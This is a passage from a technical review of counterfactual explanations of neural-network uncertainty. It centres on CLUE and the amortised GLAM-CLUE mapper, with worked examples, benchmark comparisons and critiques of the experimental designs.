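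The participants stood in for practitioners in industry, and none were chosen for their knowledge of law schools or criminal justice. The researchers showed only one pair of records per question because the survey was otherwise hard for such people to follow. The task also tested only whether people could predict the network's uncertainty, and not the uses that Antorán and colleagues had proposed, such as finding gaps in the training data.

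A smaller study used images. The researchers kept only the 4s, 7s and 9s in MNIST and deleted 520 training images of 7s that had a crossed stem or were close to one that did, then did the same for 4s with a closed top. A network trained on the remaining digits was uncertain about these shapes. Five students saw labelled examples of certain and uncertain digits and correctly predicted the network's certainty for 67% of new digits. Another five also saw a CLUE counterfactual for each uncertain example and were right 88% of the time. Because the second group had more information, the result shows that CLUE counterfactuals are useful, but not that they are better than other explanations.

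*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) found that people understood a model's predictions better and trusted them more when given counterfactuals that explained its confidence score than when given no explanation. Greater trust is a benefit only where the model deserves it. The result held for both individual examples and a chart of the possible changes. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) reports two studies of the same formats and found no evidence that the charts were easier to understand than the examples. It leaves open whether either format improves people's decisions.

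### Comparisons with feature attribution

The main alternative to counterfactuals is feature attribution. For example, *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) adapts SHAP to divide predictive entropy among the features, with separate versions for the epistemic and aleatoric parts. CLUE can produce similar attributions for an image if one treats the change in each pixel between the original and the counterfactual as that pixel's importance.

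Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, argue that this difference is a poor measure of importance. They build on integrated gradients, which start from a reference image x⁰ and add up the effect of each pixel along a straight path to the original x:

$$A_i = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial H\bigl(x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

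The shares A_i sum to H(x) − H(x⁰), so if the reference x⁰ has almost no uncertainty, they account for nearly all of the original image's uncertainty. The usual reference is a black image, but the images on the path from it to the original don't resemble the training data. Perez and colleagues instead search a VAE's latent space for a confident counterfactual with the same predicted class. They then follow a path through the latent space so that the images in between stay realistic.

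The methods are compared by blurring the pixels that each one ranks as contributing most to uncertainty and recording the largest fall in the classifier's entropy. The figures below are for blurring up to 5% of the image, measured by information content. The last column comes from a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of faces.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Smiles |
|---|---|---|---|
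| CLUE, pixel differences | 29% | 8% | 3% |
| Integrated gradients, plain reference | 51% | 20% | 8% |
| Integrated gradients, counterfactual reference | 87% | 43% | 18% |
| Perez and colleagues' latent path | 87% | 39% | 32% |

CLUE did worse than even plain integrated gradients. But integrated gradients improved greatly when a counterfactual replaced its plain reference, so CLUE's weakness seems to come from treating raw pixel differences as a measure of importance, not from the counterfactuals themselves.

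Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, ran a similar blurring test with deep ensembles and got a very different result on MNIST. Blurring up to 5% of the pixels removed 87% of the epistemic uncertainty with CLUE's ranking and 90% with δ-CLUE's, the best result of the eight methods. Their own method, UA-Backprop, removed 85% using a single backward pass of the uncertainty through the network, without a search or a generative model.

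CLUE did much worse than UA-Backprop on harder images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 63% for CLUE and 85% for UA-Backprop. On photographs of house numbers, they were 35% and 76%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of training a generative model that can change a complex image to lower its uncertainty.

The two groups used different classifiers, measured different kinds of uncertainty, and counted the blurred part of the image differently. Any of these differences could explain the gap on MNIST. CLUE's rank on simple digits therefore depends on the set-up, but both groups found it weak on photographs.

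Blurring is also an awkward test for a counterfactual. If a digit is ambiguous because its loop does not close, CLUE marks the blank pixels where the missing ink should go, but blurring those pixels will not close the loop. Antorán and colleagues consider CLUE's main advantage to be that it can propose missing features, while SHAP and similar methods can only score what is already in the image. The test also relies on the classifier's own uncertainty about blurred images, which may not have been in its training data. Perez and colleagues found that too strong a blur made every method look worse.

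Wang and colleagues also used each method's maps to direct a network's attention while training it on a few hundred to a few thousand images. Average accuracy over four datasets was 48.8% without maps, 49.3% with CLUE, 50.4% with δ-CLUE and 51.4% with UA-Backprop. On images of house numbers, CLUE's maps slightly reduced accuracy, from 60.6% to 60.0%.

More recent work has not settled how the methods rank. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares CLUE with other counterfactual methods on nine datasets, but reports no result for CLUE on some of them because CLUE failed to find a counterfactual. Schiller and colleagues, who did not test CLUE, found that different metrics favour different attribution methods. In one test, they inverted patches of MNIST digits and expected the altered pixels to rise in the uncertainty ranking,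 but with every method those pixels fell on average. Schiller and colleagues also did not evaluate any property of an explanation that requires human participants to measure.

### Does the result carry over to amortised explainers?

There appears to be no published human study of an amortised explainer of uncertainty. Ley and colleagues report none for GLAM-CLUE. They hope that CLUE's success in human experiments will carry over to their methods, and say that further experiments with people would ideally confirm this.

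The CLUE study's result may not carry over to amortised explainers, because its participants saw counterfactuals that a search had fitted to individual records. The mapper that Ley and colleagues tested applies the same shift to the code of every uncertain input in a group, so its counterfactual could include changes that a given input does not need, or miss one that it does. In the CLUE study, people who saw the result of a gradient step did worse than people who saw a random record, so a badly chosen counterfactual can mislead.

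A mapper could also match CLUE on computed measures of uncertainty and distance and still be less useful to people. In the synthetic test on COMPAS, the gradient step scored slightly better than CLUE on aleatoric uncertainty, and neither helped with epistemic uncertainty. Yet participants in the user study answered 81% of the COMPAS questions correctly with CLUE and only 49% with the gradient step. Repeating that study with the mapper's counterfactuals as a fifth condition would directly test how useful they are.

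## How is a mapper trained on certain and uncertain points?

In GLAM-CLUE, short for Global Amortised CLUE, Ley and colleagues train a mapper G to move the codes of an uncertain group so that they decode to something close to a certain group. Any trainable function could serve as the mapper, but in their experiments it is a single shift:

$$G(z) = z + \theta$$

Every uncertain input in the group gets the same shift, θ, which has as many entries as the code. The MNIST experiments reuse the VAE of Antorán and colleagues, whose codes have 20 numbers, so training a mapper means choosing 20 numbers. Ley and colleagues chose a shift because they wanted each mapper to describe its group as a whole. They expect that a neural network could produce better counterfactuals but might lose that global description.

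### Grouping by certainty and class

The classifier's uncertainty estimate divides the training data into certain and uncertain inputs, and class labels divide each part again. For MNIST, this gives a group of uncertain 4s, a group of certain 4s, and so on for each digit. The user then chooses which pairs of groups need a mapper. A mapper from uncertain 4s to certain 4s shows what would make an uncertain 4 clearer, and one to certain 9s shows what would turn it into a clear 9. Ten digits allow 100 such pairs, and Ley and colleagues tested the pairs in which the class stays the same.

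A single mapper from all uncertain inputs to all certain ones would be closer to CLUE, which also ignores class. But the change that makes a messy 4 clear probably has little in common with the change that makes a messy 0 clear, and Ley and colleagues expect a simple shift to fail for such a mapper.

The certain group is the mapper's target, so if the cut-off between certain and uncertain lets in inputs that the classifier is only fairly sure about, the mapper can learn to imitate them. One could also train only on the most certain and most uncertain inputs. The uncertain 4s in the main comparison all had entropies above 1.5. Two classes can give at most 1 bit, so the classifier was spreading its probability over at least three digits for each of these images.

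This grouping also needs enough uncertain inputs in the training data. Classifiers tend to be more confident about examples they trained on than about new ones, so the uncertain group may be small, and its members may be uncertain for different reasons from the inputs that later need explaining.

### Fitting the shift

For a pair that goes from uncertain group i to certain group j, training runs as follows.

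1. Encode every input in the uncertain group.
2. Start θ at the difference between the two groups' mean codes.
3. Add θ to every uncertain code and decode the results.
4. For each decoded input, find the nearest real input in the certain group.
5. Compute the loss, pass its derivatives back through the decoder, and adjust θ to lower it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the loss stops falling, then store θ and move on to the next pair.

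The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda_\theta \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \frac{1}{|Z_{\text{uncertain}}|}\sum_{z \in Z_{\text{uncertain}}}\ \min_{x \in X_{\text{certain}}} \lVert \mu(z+\theta) - x\rVert_2^2$$

The first term adds up the absolute sizes of the entries in θ and multiplies the sum by a weight λ_θ, which penalises large shifts. The second is the average squared distance from each decoded, shifted point to its nearest certain point. These distances are between inputs, such as images, and not between codes. (The paper also uses the letter θ for the decoder's weights, which stay fixed.)

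For the 4s in MNIST, Ley and colleagues processed the whole class of about 6,000 training images in one batch, with a learning rate of 0.1 and 30 iterations. They report that different random seeds made a negligible difference.

The starting shift, the difference between means, is a simple mapper, and Ley and colleagues also use it as a baseline. They tried a version in input space too, subtracting the average uncertain image from the average certain image and adding the result to a new image. For digits, this can produce pixel values below 0 or above 1, which they had to clip. The latent version worked better, and they also got their best results from learning the shift in latent space.

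Steps 1 to 6 don't use the classifier, which is needed only beforehand, to sort the data into certain and uncertain points. So if the targets are real certain inputs, the uncertainty estimate doesn't have to be differentiable, whereas CLUE requires one that is.

### An example with one number

Suppose each code is a single number and the decoder returns it unchanged, so codes and inputs are the same. The uncertain codes are 0 and 1, and the certain points are 4 and 5. The group means are 0.5 and 4.5, so θ starts at 4. This shift puts both codes on certain points, and the loss is just the penalty on θ.

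| λ_θ | Shift | Where 0 and 1 land | Penalty | Average squared distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 4 and 5 | 1.60 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 0.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 and 4.8 | 1.52 | 0.04 | **1.56** |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3 and 4 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 and 5 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 and 4.8 | 3.80 | 0.04 | 3.84 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 and 4 | 3.00 | 0.50 | **3.50** |

With λ_θ = 0.4, the best shift is 3.8. Shortening the shift from 4 to 3.8 lowers the penalty by 0.08 and raises the distance by only 0.04, but shortening it further would raise the distance by more than it lowers the penalty. With λ_θ = 1, the best shift is 3. The code that began at 1 lands on 4, and the code that began at 0 stops at 3, one unit short of the nearest certain point.

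As the penalty weight λ_θ grows, the best shift drops abruptly from 3.75 to 3.25 at λ_θ = 0.5, because above that weight the loss is lower with the second code close to 4 than close to 5. Around this value the loss has two local minima, so the result can depend on the starting shift. With λ_θ = 0.8, gradient descent in small steps from a shift of 4 would stop at 3.6, where the loss is 3.04, although a shift of 3.1 has a loss of 2.89.

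The example also shows why training has to continue after θ is set to the difference between means. If a third certain point is added at 21, the mean of the certain group rises to 10, so θ starts at 9.5 and moves the codes to 9.5 and 10.5, where there are no certain points. The nearest certain point to each is 5, so gradient descent shortens the shift, and with λ_θ = 0.4 it ends at 3.8 again. The difference between means depends on every certain point, however remote, whereas the trained shift depends mostly on the certain points near where the uncertain group lands.

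### What the loss leaves out

CLUE minimises the remaining uncertainty plus a weighted distance from the original input. The mapper's loss contains neither quantity. Instead, it uses closeness to certain points as a proxy for low uncertainty, and the length of θ as a proxy for distance from the original. One can therefore expect low uncertainty from a well-trained mapper, but training does not enforce it.

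Suppose the classifier in the example is certain about every input above 3.5. With λ_θ = 1, the code that stops at 3 remains uncertain, but the loss would be the same if the classifier were certain there. Training can also move codes too far. If the classifier is certain from 2.5 upwards, a shift of 2.5 would be enough for both codes, but training with λ_θ = 0.4 still moves them by 3.8.

*GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) later made this criticism of GLAM-CLUE, although Ley was also first author of the GLAM-CLUE paper. It argues that such shifts "target training data and not the model's decision boundary" and can therefore fail. Its own method, which finds counterfactuals that change a prediction, uses one direction for a group but tests the model to find how far each input has to move.

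Images add a further difficulty, because squared pixel distance does not measure what a classifier responds to. Closing the top of an open 4 makes it look more like a 9 but changes only a few pixels. A decoded image can therefore be close to a 4 the classifier is certain about and still have the stroke that made the classifier unsure.

Moving inputs towards real examples still helps to keep their features consistent with one another. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) describes a house that a model values at less than £500,000. Adding bedrooms alone might push the valuation above that figure, but the house would still have the floor area of a cheaper one. A counterfactual close to real houses in the higher price range would change the related features together. Similarly, when the aim is to explain uncertainty, the certain inputs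 are examples of what the classifier has learned to recognise, and a decoded input close to them is less likely to exploit a flaw in the classifier.

Ley and colleagues describe their loss as similar to that of Van Looveren and Klaise, who search separately for each input and add a term that pulls it towards a prototype of another class. The prototype is the average code of the K nearest examples of that class or, without an encoder, a single nearby example. They choose the prototype by its distance from the original input and then keep it fixed. GLAM-CLUE uses the single example nearest to the shifted point and chooses again after every update of θ.

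Van Looveren and Klaise also found that they could drop the prediction term from their objective. This saves a lot of computation if a user can query the model but not differentiate it, because estimating the derivative for all 784 pixels of an MNIST image takes 1,568 queries per step. They still query the model once per step to check whether the predicted class has changed. GLAM-CLUE has no such check during training, but users can add one afterwards by computing the classifier's uncertainty for the mapper's outputs, preferably on inputs outside the training data.

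The penalty also measures distance indirectly. It limits how far the code moves, and Ley and colleagues infer from their δ-CLUE experiments that this limits how far the image changes. A larger λ_θ should give counterfactuals closer to the originals but more uncertain, and training is fast enough to try many values. The penalty sums the absolute values of the entries of θ, which tends to leave some of them at zero, so only part of the code changes. This does not make the visible change sparse, because one number in the code can affect many pixels.

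### Explaining a new input

To explain a new input x₀, encode it, add the stored shift and decode the result. If e is the encoder's average output, the counterfactual is

$$x' = \mu\bigl(e(x_0) + \theta_{i \to j}\bigr)$$

This takes one pass through the encoder and one through the decoder, with no gradients and no queries to the classifier.

The user still has to choose the pair i → j, but the class of an uncertain input is often unknown. In the main MNIST comparison, Ley and colleagues avoided this difficulty by applying the 4-to-4 mapper to test digits labelled 4. For an input of unknown class, they suggest applying the mapper for every combination of classes and keeping the best counterfactual.

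The natural way to define "best" is by the objective that CLUE minimises, which is the entropy plus a weighted distance from the original input. Suppose three mappers turn an ambiguous digit into a 4 with an entropy of 0.1 after 20 pixels' worth of change, a 9 with an entropy of 0.3 after 10, and a 7 with an entropy of 0.05 after 40. With a distance weight of 0.03, the totals are 0.7, 0.6 and 1.25, so the user would see the 9. The 9 is a legitimate answer even if the writer meant a 4, because the aim is to show what would make the classifier certain, not to recover the true label.

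Choosing this way requires running the classifier again to estimate its uncertainty for every candidate. Ten mappers that each keep the class the same give 10 candidates, and the full set of pairs gives 100. If there are many classes, Ley and colleagues suggest trying only the classifier's few most probable ones. This is sensible when an input is ambiguous between two classes, but riskier when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes, since the class that needs the least change may not be among the top few.

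### Learning from searched counterfactuals

The points in the certain group don't have to be real inputs. Ley and colleagues trained three mappers for the digit 4, using the same uncertain training images but different targets.

| Mapper | Targets |
|---|---|
| GLAM 1 | Real 4s in the training data that the classifier is certain about |
| GLAM 2 | CLUE counterfactuals of the uncertain 4s, found with a distance weight λₓ of 0 |
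| GLAM 3 | CLUE counterfactuals of the uncertain 4s, found with a distance weight λₓ of 0.03 |

GLAM 2 and 3 first require a CLUE search on every uncertain 4 in the training set. Ley and colleagues report that both did better than GLAM 1 and that GLAM 3 did best.

Targets found by a CLUE search contain information that real certain points lack. A real certain 4 may be a tidy, typical 4 that has little in common with any uncertain one, so moving towards it changes slant and thickness as well as the ambiguous stroke. A CLUE search starts from an uncertain 4 and moves it only as far as lowering the objective requires. The objective includes the classifier's uncertainty, so the mapper learns about that uncertainty indirectly, through the targets. The VAE's decoder also produced these targets, so it can match them exactly, whereas it can usually only approximate a real digit. The approximation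 error adds a distance to the loss that no shift can remove.

CLUE's distance weight determines where the targets lie. With a weight of 0, the search lowers uncertainty regardless of how much the image changes, so GLAM 2 learns from targets with lower uncertainty that are farther from the original images. GLAM 3 learns from targets found with a weight of 0.03, which makes the search stop sooner. Ley and colleagues also use 0.03 in the cost function that compares the mappers, so GLAM 3 has an advantage because its targets were chosen by the same criterion used to test it.

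Training on targets close to the original inputs can also leave some inputs uncertain. In the example with codes 0 and 1, suppose the classifier becomes certain at 2.5. An ideal search would move both codes exactly to 2.5, which takes shifts of 2.5 and 1.5, but the mapper applies the same shift to both. Even without a penalty, the best shift is 2, which leaves the first code at 2 and still uncertain. With λ_θ = 0.4, the best shift is 1.8. Training on the real certain points 4 and 5 moved both codes more than twice as far, but it made both certain. A real classifier's uncertainty usually falls gradually, so stopping a little short may do little harm.

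CLUE finds one counterfactual for each input, but the mapper's loss compares each shifted point with the nearest target in the whole set, which may be another input's counterfactual. The targets may also include digits other than 4, because CLUE may turn an uncertain 4 into a different digit.

A loss that kept the pairing would be a standard one in amortised optimisation. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024), following Amos, distinguishes a regression-based loss from an objective-based loss:

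$$\ell_{\text{reg}}(x) = \lVert \hat z(x) - z^\star(x)\rVert_2^2 \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{obj}}(x) = f(\hat z(x), x)$$

Here ẑ is the prediction and z* is a solution already found by search. Only the regression-based loss uses z*. GLAM 2 and 3 resemble the regression-based kind, but they don't pair each input with its own solution. GLAM 1 fits neither kind, because a real 4 that the model is certain about is not the solution to any particular input's problem.

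Amos points out that a regression-based loss ignores the values of the objective, so it can treat two predictions as equally good even if one has a much worse objective value. For example, if the target is 4 and the classifier is certain only above 3.5, predictions of 3 and 5 are equally far from the target, but only 5 is a valid explanation. He suggests that combining regression-based and objective-based losses could work well when only a few examples have solutions.

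An objective-based mapper would choose θ to minimise CLUE's own cost, averaged over the uncertain group:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Bigl[H\bigl(y \mid \mu(z_n+\theta)\bigr) + \lambda_x\lVert \mu(z_n+\theta) - x_n\rVert_1\Bigr]$$

None of the three mappers uses this loss. It would bring uncertainty back into training, but each iteration would require computing the classifier's uncertainty and its gradient for every input in the group. With 300 sets of classifier weights, 1,000 uncertain inputs and 30 iterations, this would take 9 million passes in each direction. CLUE searches for the same inputs could take up to 10.5 million. Training on this loss could therefore take no more computation than preparing the targets for GLAM 2 or 3. Comparing the resulting mapper with those two would show how much worse the indirect loss performs.

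### Comparison with Transitive Global Translations

Ley and colleagues took the idea of one shift for a whole group from Transitive Global Translations, or TGT, a method that Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*. TGT has nothing to do with uncertainty. Its purpose is to explain clusters, such as those that appear when a biologist compresses measurements of thousands of genes per cell into a two-dimensional map. For two clusters, it finds a shift δ of the original measurements that makes the map place cells from the first cluster in the second. Its loss is

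$$\lVert r(\bar x_i + \delta) - \bar r_j \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert\delta\rVert_1$$

where r is the function that produces the map, x̄ᵢ is the average input in the first cluster, and r̄ⱼ is the average position of the second cluster on the map.

| | TGT | GLAM-CLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Clusters on a low-dimensional map | Certain and uncertain inputs of each class |
| What the shift changes | The input features | The latent code |
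| Target | The average position of the target group | The nearest certain input |
| Where closeness is measured | On the map | Among the decoded inputs |
| Shift in the opposite direction | Always the negative | Not required |

Plumb and colleagues also considered a loss based on the nearest member of the target group, but did not use it because they thought taking the minimum might make it hard to optimise. GLAM-CLUE uses this kind of loss. Training towards the average pulls every point to the middle of a group, whereas an uncertain digit only has to reach the nearest certain one.

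Both methods penalise the sum of absolute changes, but TGT does so mainly to make δ short enough to read. In one test, two variables determined four groups, a third was noise, and a fourth was a near copy of the first. To move between two of the groups, the difference between means changed the first variable by 1.02 and its copy by 1.03. TGT left the copy unchanged and worked equally well. On the cell data, the difference between means had many hundreds of non-zero entries. With only the 250 largest kept, it no longer moved cells reliably from one cluster to another, while a TGT shift with 250 entries did.

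A reader can interpret such a shift directly as a list of genes and how much each one changes. GLAM-CLUE's shift is a list of changes to a code, which is hard to interpret until the decoder turns it into an image, and the same θ can alter different pixels in different digits.

TGT also requires its shifts to be consistent. Symmetry means that the shift from group i to group j is the inverse of the shift from j to i. Transitivity means that going from i to j and then from j to k has the same effect as going directly from i to k:

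$$G_{i\to j} = G_{j\to i}^{-1} \qquad\qquad G_{i\to k} = G_{j\to k}\circ G_{i\to j}$$

Plumb and colleagues ensure these properties by choosing one reference group and learning a shift from it to each other group. If the shifts from the reference group to groups 1 and 2 are 3 and 5, the shift from 1 to 2 is 5 − 3 = 2, and the shift from 2 to 1 is −2. Each training step picks a random pair of groups, computes the shift between them from the reference shifts, and adjusts the reference shifts it used. Without these constraints, separately trained explanations of three groups could contradict each other.

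Symmetry is much less useful for uncertainty, because users want to move from uncertain inputs to certain ones and rarely the other way. The shifts between two classes are not opposites either. Suppose uncertain 4s have codes around 0, uncertain 9s around 1, certain 4s around −3 and certain 9s around 5. An uncertain 4 needs a shift of 5 to become a certain 9, and an uncertain 9 needs a shift of −4 to become a certain 4. If the two shifts had to be opposites, the best compromise would be 4.5 and −4.5, and each would miss its target by 0.5.

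Ley and colleagues give a different reason for dropping symmetry. They argue that the certain inputs occupy a bounded region and the uncertain ones an infinitely large one, so many uncertain points should map to the same certain point, and such a mapping has no inverse. This is a good argument for more flexible mappers, but the mapper they tested is a shift, which never maps two different codes to the same one, and subtracting θ always reverses it. Plumb and colleagues show the practical consequence with two clouds of points of unequal spread. Shifting the wide cloud onto the narrow one leaves many points outside the target, because a shift cannot bring points closer together.

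Transitivity fails because the mappers can't be chained. A mapper from uncertain 4s to certain 7s produces a certain 7, but a mapper from 7s to 9s takes an uncertain 7 as input. Ley and colleagues consider direct mappings from uncertain points to certain ones sufficient.

GLAM-CLUE drops the constraints and trains each pair separately, so each shift can fit its own pair without having to agree with the others. However, this can require more shifts. If TGT treated the certain and uncertain inputs of each digit as separate groups, there would be 20 groups, and 19 reference shifts would determine the shift between any two of them. GLAM-CLUE needs up to 100 shifts to connect every uncertain class with every certain one.

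## Are a mapper's explanations as good as searched ones?

Ley and colleagues conclude that GLAM-CLUE's counterfactuals are of "comparable quality" to CLUE's. Their main evidence is an experiment on the handwritten 4s in the MNIST test set for which the classifier's entropy exceeded 1.5. They applied mappers trained to turn uncertain 4s into certain ones. There were probably about 47 of these digits, since CLUE took 220 seconds to process them all, at 4.68 seconds each.

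The experiment scored each counterfactual by its remaining entropy H, its distance d from the original image, and a combined score, H + 0.03d, where lower is better. At this weight, removing 1.5 units of entropy offsets at most 50 pixels' worth of change.

### Results against the baselines

Ley and colleagues compared the three mappers with CLUE and with four simple baselines.

| Scheme | How it makes the counterfactual | Setting that limits the change |
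|---|---|---|
| Difference between means, input space | Adds the average certain 4 minus the average uncertain 4 to the image | None |
| Difference between means, latent space | Does the same with codes, then decodes | None |
| Nearest neighbour, input space | Uses the certain training 4 with the closest image | None |
| Nearest neighbour, latent space | Uses the certain training 4 with the closest code | None |
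| GLAM 1, 2 and 3 | Add a trained shift to the code, then decode | λ_θ |
| CLUE 1 | Searches for the lowest uncertainty | None (λₓ = 0) |
| CLUE 2 | Searches for the lowest cost | λₓ = 0.03 |

The paper shows the results as plotted distributions, with no table of averages. The baselines reached low uncertainty but moved much farther from the original digits. GLAM-CLUE's costs were lower on average than any baseline's and varied less. GLAM 3 did best of the three mappers, and GLAM 1, the only one trained on real 4s, did worst. Ley and colleagues report similar results for the other digits. For the credit data, they report a speed-up but no comparison of quality.

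The nearest-neighbour baselines move so far because they replace the digit with a 4 that someone else wrote. The latent difference between means is a closer comparison, because GLAM-CLUE's training starts from that shift. GLAM 1's advantage over this baseline therefore measures what training adds when the targets are real digits.

GLAM-CLUE can trade uncertainty for distance through λ_θ, but the baselines had no way to do so. If a baseline removes plenty of uncertainty but goes too far, the obvious fix is to go only part of the way, for example by adding 60% of the difference between means. One could choose the percentage on the training data in seconds. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether some of GLAM-CLUE's advantage comes from using a shorter shift.

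The comparison with CLUE 2 is also surprising, because CLUE 2 searches separately for each digit to minimise the same cost that the experiment measures. A perfect search could never do worse than a mapper, and the two would tie only if one shift were the best choice for every digit. If GLAM-CLUE really matches CLUE 2, either the uncertain 4s all need much the same change or the search often stops at a poor local minimum. Running the search from several starting points for each digit would show which explanation is right.

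### Keeping the class

Ley and colleagues also report that the classifier labelled 98% of GLAM-CLUE's counterfactuals as 4s, compared with 87% of CLUE's. If both percentages refer to the same 47 or so digits, they correspond to about 46 and 41, a difference of five. Even if the two methods differed only on those five digits, all in GLAM-CLUE's favour, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.06.

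The comparison is also uneven. CLUE could turn an ambiguous 4 into a clear 9, whereas the experimenters used the true labels to choose which digits to give the 4-to-4 mapper. Ley and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that CLUE "simply minimises uncertainty and is not class specific". A fair test would either add a penalty to CLUE's objective for any class other than 4, or withhold the label and choose among the mappers for all ten digits by cost.

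Keeping the class does not measure an explanation's quality, because replacing every uncertain digit with the same confident 4 would score 100% without explaining anything.

### The claim to match the state of the art

Ley and colleagues did not test GLAM-CLUE against leading counterfactual methods, arguing that explaining uncertainty is a separate task that should come before explaining predictions. They still claim that GLAM-CLUE matches those methods. They say that CLUE performs on a par with the state of the art on the CARLA benchmark and that, "by extension, so too does our scheme".

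Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021), in *CARLA*, compared 11 methods, including CLUE but not GLAM-CLUE, on recourse, which means showing people how to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. They used three tabular datasets, on income, reoffending and credit, and two classifiers, a small neural network and a logistic regression. They measured the size of the change, how often the prediction changed as intended, how many changes were unnecessary, how often a method altered features that should have stayed fixed, such as age or sex, and the time taken. To gauge how well the data supported a counterfactual, they counted how many of its five nearest neighbours the classifier put in the same class. They did not measure the uncertainty that remained after the change.

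CLUE's results were mixed even on these measures. Among the methods that account for links between features, CLUE and another VAE-based method, REVISE, made the smallest total changes by small margins, but changed the most features. On income data, CLUE's neighbour score was the highest in this group with the neural network (0.82) and the lowest with logistic regression (0.33). On credit data with 11 features, an average of more than nine of CLUE's changes per person were unnecessary, meaning that any one of them could be undone without altering the new prediction.

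The argument therefore combines two comparisons made on different tasks. CARLA compared CLUE with other methods at changing predictions on tabular data, while Ley and colleagues compared GLAM-CLUE with CLUE at reducing uncertainty on digits. A method can match CLUE at the second task and still fail at the first. The mappers that Ley and colleagues tested would probably fail CARLA's success measure, because they were trained to keep the class and CARLA counts only counterfactuals that change it. A fair test would need a mapper from people with unfavourable predictions to people with confidently favourable ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues designed CARLA so that others can add methods, so this test would be practical.

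### How much does decoding contribute?

As with CLUE, some of the fall in uncertainty may come from encoding and decoding the digit, and not from moving its code. If e(x₀) is the code of the original x₀ and μ is the decoder, the total fall in uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$H(x_0)-H\bigl(\mu(e(x_0)+\theta)\bigr)=\underbrace{H(x_0)-H\bigl(\mu(e(x_0))\bigr)}_{\text{decoding}}+\underbrace{H\bigl(\mu(e(x_0))\bigr)-H\bigl(\mu(e(x_0)+\theta)\bigr)}_{\text{shift}}$$

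Suppose a digit has an entropy of 1.6, its plain reconstruction has 0.7, and the mapper's counterfactual has 0.2. The mapper appears to remove 1.4, but the VAE's reconstruction alone removes 0.9 of that.

There is good evidence that a VAE's imprecise decoding can itself lower uncertainty. When Ley and colleagues shortened their VAE's latent codes in the δ-CLUE experiments, the counterfactuals became blurrier and less uncertain, which they attribute to the VAE falling back on generic, smoothed shapes. Antorán and colleagues likewise found that a small VAE removed much of a digit's uncertainty before any search. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that counterfactuals from CLUE and REVISE change many features because the decoding is imprecise.

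The effect should be weaker with the 20-number codes used in the GLAM-CLUE experiment, since longer codes allow more accurate copies. But digits with entropies above 1.5 are among the strangest in the dataset, and the VAE probably copies those worst. Because they were selected for their extreme entropy, almost any smoothing is also likely to lower it.

A control that encodes and decodes each digit with no shift would measure the effect of reconstruction alone. Antorán and colleagues in effect measured this for CLUE when they varied the size of the VAE. Ley and colleagues report no such control in their comparison of GLAM-CLUE with CLUE and the baselines. The control would need no new training. The best shift shrinks to zero as λ_θ increases, so plain reconstruction is one end of the mapper's trade-off between uncertainty and distance.

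The control also matters for the claim that GLAM-CLUE and CLUE are equally good. Both use the same decoder, so if decoding removes most of the uncertainty, both will score well even if the shift and the search are poor. Comparing only the reductions beyond plain reconstruction would make any difference between the methods easier to see.

### The amortisation gap

The loss in quality from using one shared function has received much more study in VAEs, where the encoder is the shared function. For each image, the encoder outputs an approximate distribution q over the codes that could have produced it. Training maximises a score, 𝓛[q], which can never exceed log p(x), the log-probability that the VAE assigns to the image x. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the shortfall in two:

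$$\log p(x)-\mathcal{L}[q]=\underbrace{\log p(x)-\mathcal{L}[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^*]-\mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortisation gap}}$$

Here q* is the best permitted distribution for that image. The permitted kind is usually a simple bell curve for each number in the code, and the approximation gap exists because this may not fit the true distribution. The amortisation gap exists because the encoder does not output q* for every image.

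Cremer and colleagues measured the gaps by training a VAE and then optimising q separately for each of 1,000 images (100 for CIFAR-10). The results below are for the simple bell-curve q and are given in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Dataset | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap | Amortisation share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
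| CIFAR-10, simplified | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |

The amortisation gap made up more of the total on harder images. Larger encoders reduced it from 1.34 to 1.11 on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. These figures can't be applied to explanations, because a VAE's decoder learns alongside its encoder and, as Cremer and colleagues show, adapts to the kind of approximation in use. The classifier and VAE are already fixed when a mapper's training begins, so they can't adapt to the mapper.

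The same reasoning can still separate the ways in which a mapper falls short. A shift is never too simple for a single input, since some shift leads from its code to any other code. It is too simple only as a rule for many inputs that need different shifts. Write C for the average cost over a set of inputs, θ̂ for the trained shift, θ* for the single shift with the lowest average cost, G for a more flexible mapper such as a neural network, and C* for the average cost when each input gets its own best counterfactual. Then

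$$C(\hat\theta)-C^*=\underbrace{C(\hat\theta)-C(\theta^*)}_{\text{indirect training loss}}+\underbrace{C(\theta^*)-C(G)}_{\text{too simple a mapper}}+\underbrace{C(G)-C^*}_{\text{sharing one mapper}}$$

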